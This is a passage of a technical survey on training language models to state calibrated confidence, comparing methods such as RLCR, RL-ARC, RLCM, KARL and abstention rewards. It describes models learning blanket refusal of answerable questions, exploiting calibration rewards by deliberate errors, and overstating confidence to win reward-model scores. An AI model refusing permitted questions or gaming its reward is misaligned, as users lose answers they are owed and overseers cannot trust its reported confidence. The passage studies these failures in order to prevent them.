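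RLCR's results are a test of whether separation is necessary. Two later groups reran RLCR to compare it with their own methods: Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. The table shows accuracy on questions similar to those used in training.

| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Correctness-only | RLCR |
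|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% |
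| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (reasoning version) | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-7B (reasoning version) | Mathematics | 62.1% | 61.0% |

RLCR was less accurate in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the calibration term didn't reduce accuracy. The typical loss was about one percentage point, but one model lost more than seven. Damani and colleagues conclude that the term doesn't hurt accuracy, and each of their four differences, taken alone, is small enough to be chance.

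That supports the worry about joint training, but separating the two goals didn't work better when Damani and colleagues tried it. They took the model trained only for correctness and then rewarded only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy was 62.0%, no better than RLCR's. ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69, so the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that correctness-only training may make it harder for a model to learn to estimate its confidence afterward, or that training for each goal helps with the other.

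*Rewarding Doubt* supports the first explanation. It also separates the two and reached an AUROC of 0.86, but it started with a general-purpose chat model that hadn't just gone through correctness-only training. The questions and models differ too much for a firm conclusion. For a team whose model already answers well enough, training only the confidence is less risky, because the team can stop as soon as AUROC fails to improve. RLCR makes more sense when the team already plans to run reinforcement learning for accuracy.

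Developers can lower the weight of the squared error, and any weight from 0 to 1 passes the test for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues varied this weight and found a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration, with no setting that consistently improved both.

### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. Their method, RL-ARC, starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is right, so that the two confidences agree, and a multiple of r² when the answer is wrong.

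This recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in their experiments. The reasoning version of Llama, for example, scored 56.7% instead of 52.1%. ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC on those questions stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B, so most of the benefit came from a better overall level of confidence.

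The extra terms may explain that, because they reward a model for understating its confidence. If both multiples were 0.5, a model that is right 70% of the time would get the highest average reward by stating about 63%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated confidence brings it closer to their accuracy. On questions where a model was already calibrated, the same terms would make it underconfident.

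RLCM, a method from Wang and colleagues, scores confidence during the reasoning. It interrupts the model at several points and has it answer several times from each one. A probe estimates the chance of a right answer at the same points. The reward is higher when the probe's estimates are higher at points that mostly lead to right answers than at points that mostly lead to wrong ones.

On five mathematics tests, RLCM averaged 61.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.09, while RLCR averaged 61.0% and 0.19. This comparison favors RLCM because RLCM uses a probe and RLCR uses written confidence. With a probe, even training that rewarded only correctness had an ECE of 0.13, lower than RLCR's. In a fairer comparison on three hard tests, where every version used a probe, scoring only the final confidence with the squared error gave ECEs of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.32. Scoring intermediate points with the squared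 error lowered these to 0.10, 0.06 and 0.17, and RLCM's own reward lowered them to 0.07, 0.06 and 0.12. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring intermediate points, which helped with either reward. On the easiest test, RLCR had the lowest ECE of any method, 0.07, compared with 0.13 for RLCM.

RLCM is hard to recommend yet for a factual product, because a simple lookup involves little reasoning to check and the probe requires an open-weight model. RL-ARC only requires the model to add a number to its reply, and it scored slightly better than RLCR on factual questions in both accuracy and ECE.

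### From small models to large ones

All the models trained in these studies have about 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models behind most commercial products. But the reward calculation doesn't depend on model size, so if deliberate errors increase a small model's expected reward, they also do so for a large model with the same chance of being right.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. Even among small models, newer ones sometimes gained less. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. Large models may also discriminate better to begin with. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.84 on SimpleQA without this training, while their trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.70. A large model that already discriminates well may need only recalibration.

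Larger models could hack the reward either more or less often than smaller ones. A more accurate model has fewer questions on which giving up earns more reward than trying to answer. But Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a reward for calibration alone. A model that explores more strategies during training also has more chances to find one that exploits the reward.

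A team can estimate part of this risk before paying for a large training run. It samples about 20 answers to each of a few hundred training questions, grades them, and computes the expected reward on each question for a model that reports its confidence accurately. If the expected reward is negative on a third of the questions, the model could get a higher total reward by giving up on a third of the training set. Under RLCR, the expected reward is never negative because it equals p², where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct.

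## Keeping calibration through the rest of training

Developers also train their models to please users, follow instructions and solve problems, and each kind of training can undo a model's calibration. Some of the damage comes from the rewards, and some from the algorithm that trains the model on them.

### How preference training favors confident wording

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the reply they chose a higher score. Its loss for each pair is

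−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference into a probability. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Raters often can't check a fact, so a confident reply may beat a hedged one even when both are wrong. The reward model learns this pattern and passes it on to the product model.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a study in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases, which suggests that the bias against hedging comes from the preference data. Plain statements scored higher than even emphatic ones, so training on these scores rewards a model most for leaving out how confident it is.

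Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias when confidence was expressed as a number. They added a confidence score to replies from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply. The reward models consistently favored a reply with a score from 7 to 10 over the same reply with a score from 0 to 3, even for the worse replies.

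They then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA. Mean confidence is calculated from the other figures, assuming the model was overconfident throughout.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 93% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 94% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| The same, with requests for confidence | 77.5% | almost 100% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
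| Corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Corrected reward (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 82% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Ordinary preference training did little harm to calibration here. It raised Llama's ECE in only 3 of 12 comparisons, partly because it also made the model more accurate. Calibration got much worse when the researchers asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and used the uncorrected reward model to rate the replies. The model learned to state almost 100% confidence every time. A team that adds confidence requests to preference training should therefore correct the reward model first.

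PPO-M does this by training the reward model further on the same pairs. The reward model learns to score a chosen reply higher when it states high confidence, and a rejected reply higher when it states low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score s from the reply, obtains the reply's score r, compares r with a running average r̄, and uses

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

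For a reply that scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8.

Neither method needs graded answers, but neither raised AUROC in this test, so recalibration might have helped as much. PPO-C's reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in the stated confidence s, a model maximizes it by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. That score reflects whether people would like the reply, not whether it is correct. For factual prompts with known answers, a calibration reward such as RLCR is a better choice.

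Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench's successor. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

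The paper also describes a correction that takes little compute. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal states separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along this direction from each answer's internal state before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five models, and average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

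Fein and colleagues used the same technique on replies labeled with low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model could pick the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half of each component didn't lower it for any of the five models, so half strength is the safer starting point. They didn't train a chat model with the corrected scores, so the benefit to a finished product is still unknown.

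### How GRPO can cause overconfidence

Even a proper scoring rule can produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts the reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division causes overconfidence when the outcome is uncertain.

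Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model gives this answer in every reply, but states 70% confidence in half of them and 90% in the other half. The reward is the negative squared error.

| Outcome | Reward at 70% | Reward at 90% | 90%, minus the group average | 90%, after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Wrong (30% of the time) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
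| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Training correctly makes the 90% replies less likely without the division, but more likely with it. Stating 90% gets the better reward more often but loses by more when the answer is wrong, and the division discards the size of that loss. If the chance of being right were below 50%, the same effect would push confidence down towards zero.

For larger groups with more varied confidence, the average push towards a given confidence is roughly

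p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀.

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, r₁ is the reward for that confidence when it is right, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the group's average reward and typical standard deviation in that case. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities for a wrong answer. As the model's confidence rises, σ₀ grows larger than σ₁. This shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so confidence rises further.

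Bereket and Leskovec first tested this in a simulation with 20 types of question, using the log score as the reward. GRPO drove confidence to the highest available value for question types with a chance above one half and to the lowest for the rest. GRPO's ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for GRPO without the division and the algorithms PPO and RLOO.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. GRPO's ECE was 0.29, while the alternatives' was 0.04 or less. All the methods were about equally accurate, but GRPO's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the alternatives, and recalibration can't fix that difference.

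If a model can't tell which of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong, the outcomes are as unpredictable for training purposes as those of an experiment, even though a factual question has a fixed answer. The bias is probably weaker when a group of replies includes both right and wrong answers, because the difference between those dominates the standard deviation. Not dividing by the standard deviation has no drawback, so teams that train stated confidence with GRPO should leave that step out.

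### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Correctness-only reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to say "I don't know". Developers can instead give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and something in between, r, for abstaining. Answering then pays when 2p − 1 exceeds r, which is the earlier threshold rule with

t = (1 + r)/2.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried several values of r. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a factual benchmark, and gave the model search results with each question. The last two columns show the scores for 100 questions with error penalties of 1 and 3.

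| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | +5 | −82 |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | +21 | −58 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | +31 | −23 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | +37 | −2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +35 | +3 |

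Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but that result depends on their scoring a wrong answer as −1. With an error penalty of 3, a reward of +0.5 does best, as the formula predicts. A team should therefore choose r based on its own error penalty instead of copying a published value.

*Honesty over Accuracy* keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its right answers fell by only about one percentage point. At a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the problems and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%.

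Whenever errors carried a penalty, these models also scored better than one trained in the style of RLCR to state its confidence. But each was trained for a single penalty. When the researchers trained one model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt, it responded only weakly. A product that needs different penalties for errors on trivia and tax questions is therefore easier to build with a model that states its confidence.

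### When the reward teaches blanket refusal

A model will learn to refuse everything if the reward sets a threshold that it can't reach. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite 2B was right 47% of the time and Qwen3 4B was right 68% of the time.

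| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so most of these percentages could be off by up to 10 points, but Granite's shift to refusing everything is far too large to be chance. The shift also makes sense, because a model that is right 47% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right does best by refusing every question at any threshold above 47%. The sampling check from the previous section can also show how many questions the model could answer above the intended threshold.

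Blanket refusal can also appear when the reward is reasonable, because GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always scores above average, so training makes it more likely. If the model comes to abstain on everything, all replies in a group earn the same reward and learning stops. With a reward of 0 for abstaining and small batches of 64, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% abstention.

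A surge in refusals can be temporary. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy ones at step 80 but 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually declined everything.

KARL avoids the trap by making the reward for abstaining depend on the group of sampled replies. Abstaining earns −1 if at least one reply in the group is right and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the data uses this reward and the other half rewards only right answers. In the second, all the data uses this reward. The table shows the results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

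| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 0 for abstaining | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, with a first stage of correctness only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

Compared with the fixed reward, KARL gains 7.8 points of right answers and adds 5.2 points of wrong ones, so it is better only when the error penalty is below 1.5. This is because KARL treats a question as known if the model gets it right even once. With eight attempted answers per group, a question the model gets right 10% of the time counts as known 57% of the time, and abstaining on it then earns −1.

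As another safeguard, developers can penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer, so a model could earn the maximum by refusing every question. But with a moderate drift penalty, Qwen3-8B lost less than 15% of its accuracy and abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

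In the ideal case, training with a drift penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same while wrong answers become rarer. If the model originally gave a right answer to a question 90% of the time, gave a wrong one 8% of the time and abstained 2% of the time, removing all the wrong answers would leave 98% right answers and 2% abstentions. If it was originally right 5% of the time, wrong 90% of the time and abstained 5% of the time, it would then abstain half the time.

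In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have the model label each answer "sure" or "unsure" instead of refusing. The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of ten sampled answers agree with the labeled answer, and for "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from settling on a wrong answer that is easy to repeat consistently.

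The model was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on others. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered 68% of questions correctly before training. After training, it gave correct answers marked "sure" to 62%. With R-Tuning, the method described earlier that uses supervised training on "I don't know" targets, the figure was only 26%. Training a model to refuse can therefore make it refuse questions on new topics that it could have answered. Like any signal based on agreement, the labels miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

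### What decides between answering and abstaining

Models often contain information about whether a question is answerable, but it doesn't affect their replies enough. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of the reply, they took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

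To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They added pressure to turn every dial up, then pressure to turn every dial down, and selected the parts whose dials did not move with the pressure. These parts made up about 5% of a typical model.

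The parts of the model that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by ten nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by as much as 1,000 still left many unsupported answers.

A small classifier that reads these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two new datasets, the accuracy gain was 6.9 points. The method requires an open-weight model and covers only unanswerable questions, such as those with missing information. It wasn't tested on wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, which are the main problem for most products. The study examined only finished chat models, so it can't show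 which training stage made the abstention signals too weak.

### Ordering the stages

The last row of the KARL table is the best evidence on the order of training stages. After a first stage that rewarded only right answers, the model never said "I don't know", so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Damani and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained confidence after a correctness-only stage, which resulted in an AUROC of 0.53. Developers should therefore include some examples that reward abstention or calibrated confidence in every stage, even if the main confidence training comes last.

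Fine-tuning can restore abstention in a model that has stopped abstaining, but it can also reduce the number of correct answers. Granite almost never abstained on mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, read "I don't know". Because the choice was random, the data taught the model to use the phrase but not when to use it. After further reinforcement learning, the model declined 39% of the problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong for reinforcement learning alone. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the fine-tuned model scores higher only when a wrong answer loses about 4 points or more.

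Calibration data can also take up too much of a later training stage. Leng and colleagues found that general chat quality fell as more prompts contained the same request for a confidence score. When a quarter of single-turn prompts contained the request, Llama trained with a corrected reward model scored 8.05 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, about the same as the 8.00 it scored with ordinary preference training. The researchers attribute the drop in quality to repetition, so varying the wording of the request should help.

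### Measuring again after each stage

Developers should run the same private test after every stage and check AUROC and the abstention rate as well as ECE. Suppose preference training raises the invented product's three confidence levels from 95%, 80% and 60% to 99%, 97% and 95%, without changing its answers. ECE gets much worse, but the levels stay in the same order, so recalibration restores 80%, 60% and 30%, and the product still scores +100 at L = 3. If the training instead moves every answer to 95%, recalibration can only relabel them all as 64%, so the product has to decline every question and scores 0. In that case, the team should return to the version from before that stage and change the reward.

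### What published guidelines ask for

Developers' public rules for their models support this kind of training. In the OpenAI Model Spec's ranking of answers, mentioned earlier, a confident right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

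The ranking doesn't set a penalty for errors, but a team can use it to test a reward model. The team can write right and wrong versions of a few hundred factual answers, each with and without a hedge, and count how often the model's scores follow the ranking. It can also give human raters the ranking, along with the correct answers, because a rater who doesn't know that two replies are wrong has no reason to favor the hedged one.

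## Wording uncertainty and marking it in long answers

A product with a calibrated confidence score for each answer still has to convey it to users, and most chat products do this in words. A phrase such as "probably" has to match the model's confidence, and readers have to understand it as the developer intended. In a long answer, a single phrase or number, however well it is chosen, can't describe ten claims that differ in how likely they are to be right.

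### What readers take "likely" to mean

Researchers have asked people to put numbers on probability phrases since at least the 1960s, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several of these studies. In one from 1967, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In another, from 1982, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. With an error penalty of 3, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right, so two people who read the same "likely" could reasonably make opposite decisions.

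Training in statistics doesn't seem to make people agree on what probability phrases mean. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) collected interpretations of 29 phrases from 881 people and found wide disagreement among statisticians as well as non-statisticians.

"Possible" is an especially poor word for expressing uncertainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 language models with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of human readers. On average, people took "possible" to mean a probability of about 37%, but some read it as close to zero and others as close to 50%. The models averaged 51%. They were closer to people on the other ten phrases, though most models read "unlikely" and "improbable" as somewhat more probable than people do.

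In the human benchmark, the average probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%, so "unlikely to be wrong" may convey about 15 points more confidence than "likely to be right". Earlier work that Petridis and colleagues cite also found that people interpret negative wording less precisely. A product should therefore describe the chance that an answer is right.

### Certainty phrases in five languages

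A phrase that conveys uncertainty well in English may not do so in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include a phrase expressing their certainty. Human annotators, and classifiers trained on their labels, sorted the phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate and strong ("I am 100% sure").

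They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers: share wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
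| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers: share wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers: share wrong | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded answers: share wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| People who relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strong phrases than it was in general, so those phrases carried some information, while Llama's carried almost none. Llama's accuracy in German was below the 25% expected from guessing, so translation or formatting problems may have made its results look worse.

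The models' hedging followed the habits of each language. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese replies but only about 4% of its English ones. The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging didn't protect Japanese readers. Multiplying reliance by the error rate of strongly worded answers gives a risk of 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The two factors were measured on different questions, so these figures are better for comparing languages than for predicting how often users will be misled.

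Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so an unhedged sentence is in effect the most confident wording a product can use.

### Choosing phrases from a table

The simplest way to keep wording consistent is to have the product's code map each confidence number to a phrase. A team could start from the table in *MetaFaith* (2025), which puts "almost certain" at 92%, "highly likely" at 87%, "very good chance" at 81%, "likely" at 71%, "probably" at 69%, "better than even" at 58%, "about even" at 51% and "probably not" at 25%.

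The code should use the recalibrated number to look up the phrase, because the invented product's raw confidence would give a phrase that is too strong at every level.

| Stated confidence | Phrase it would get | Share right | Phrase it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost certain | 80% | very good chance |
| 80% | very good chance | 60% | better than even |
| 60% | better than even | 30% | probably not |

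The last phrase in the table does not always work as an answer. "The bridge probably did not open in 1932" is an odd reply to someone who asked when it opened. When confidence in an answer is below about 50%, it is better for the product to decline or to offer the answer as one of several candidates.

Three or four phrases with well-separated meanings are enough, since readers won't notice a difference of two percentage points between "likely" and "probably". *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) cites evidence that people allow a wider range of meanings for other people's phrases than for their own. A table matching phrases to probabilities should therefore give each phrase a narrower range for writing than for interpreting what someone else wrote. If readers take "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 85%, the product might use it only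 for probabilities between 65% and 75%.

### Leaving the wording to the model

A developer can instead put the table in the model's instructions and let the model choose the phrase, as *MetaFaith* does. This produces smoother text, but the model has to estimate its confidence and then apply the table correctly. Petridis and colleagues tested only the second step. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked the same model what number the phrase meant. Most models were consistent, especially the most capable ones, but a few did no better than chance.

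Without a table, a model might still use phrases in its own consistent way. If "perhaps" always meant 90% in one model's replies, a developer could translate it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for such consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted the sentence. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

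These averages didn't carry over well from one set of questions to another. For GPT-5, a phrase's average missed the internal confidence of individual sentences by 11 points within the same set, but by 26 points on a different one. The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but mostly because unhedged sentences ranked as the most confident. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A developer can therefore learn much more about a model's confidence from whether it hedged than from which hedge it used.

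### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Training can tie a model's expressed confidence more closely to its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research (2026) developed the most complete method so far in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained models to write a number expressing their confidence after every sentence, then had another model turn the numbers into phrases. Metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, here refers to a model's estimate of how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence.

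The model first learns the format through ordinary fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, it then writes 32 replies to each question. A judge model compares each sentence with other sampled replies. The sentence's internal confidence is the share of those replies that agree with it, with unclear cases counting as half. The main part of the reward, f, is higher when the model's stated numbers are close to these shares. The rest, o, covers correctness, calibration against the facts, and format.

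The new step is a self-assessment. The model sees its own reply and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose two confidences differ by less than 10 points, and computes

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

In this version of GRPO, a reply with an above-average f gets extra weight:

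advantage = (o − average o) + (1 + Z)(f − average f).

The method leaves out the factor (1 + Z) for the other replies. Where the factor does apply, suppose three of a reply's four sentences match, so the actual figure is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and the weight is 2. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the weight is 1.75. A poor self-assessment therefore reduces a good reply's bonus but never causes the method to treat it as a bad reply. The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can cause overconfidence.

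The model also helps choose its training questions. It answers a large set of questions, hedging when its confidence is low, and rates how well the wording of each answer fits that confidence. It is then trained on the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated examples. All the examples come from PopQA, which includes questions about many obscure people and works.

In the last stage, a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply. For each sentence, it receives several phrases that fit the number, plus notes on style and audience. It must leave the facts unchanged. A team can change the style later without repeating the training.

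The table shows averages over ten sets of questions. The match score is about 0.5 when expressed confidence is constant or random and 1 when it matches internal confidence perfectly. The Brier score compares internal confidence with correctness.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Accuracy | Brier | Qwen3-8B: match | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
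| Prompt in the style of *MetaFaith* | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With self-assessment, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| With self-assessment, phrases | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The full method gave the best match for both models, and changing from numbers to phrases reduced the match only a little. With only a prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, although they were far more accurate than the small models.

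It is less clear how much the self-assessment contributes. Even a prediction off by half the scale leaves the weight at 1.75, so the method nearly doubles the importance of matching for most good replies, however well the model judges itself. The comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of this added weight from that of the self-assessment. The training also seems sensitive to its data. When Liu and colleagues picked the training questions at random, Qwen's match score was still 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

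Human raters preferred the rewritten phrases to those from fine-tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. They weren't asked what probability each phrase conveyed, and varied phrases can be harder for users to interpret consistently. A product that answers factual questions may be better off repeating a few phrases whose meanings users can learn.

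### When the wording matches but the confidence is wrong

All these match scores compare a model's words with its own internal confidence, not with the facts. If a model gives the same wrong date in all 20 samples, its internal confidence is 100%, and a model perfectly trained to match its wording to that confidence will say it is certain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They still consider faithful wording a good goal because it depends only on the model's own state, which makes it easier to achieve than knowing what is true.

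That argument makes sense for researchers, but users want to know whether the date is right. After the full training, Llama's Brier score over the ten sets was 0.26, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by putting 41%, its overall accuracy, on every answer. The trained model reported its internal confidence faithfully, but that confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment had a better Brier score, 0.20, although its match score was lower.

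A team can partly correct miscalibrated wording by recalibrating the model's confidence score before converting it to a phrase. If sentences scored at 95% are right 80% of the time, the code should pass 80% to the rewriting step. The wording then reflects how often such sentences are right, rather than the model's internal confidence. Recalibration can't identify which of those sentences are wrong.

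### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

There is a 32% chance of exactly one error and a 9% chance of two or more. For the answer to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

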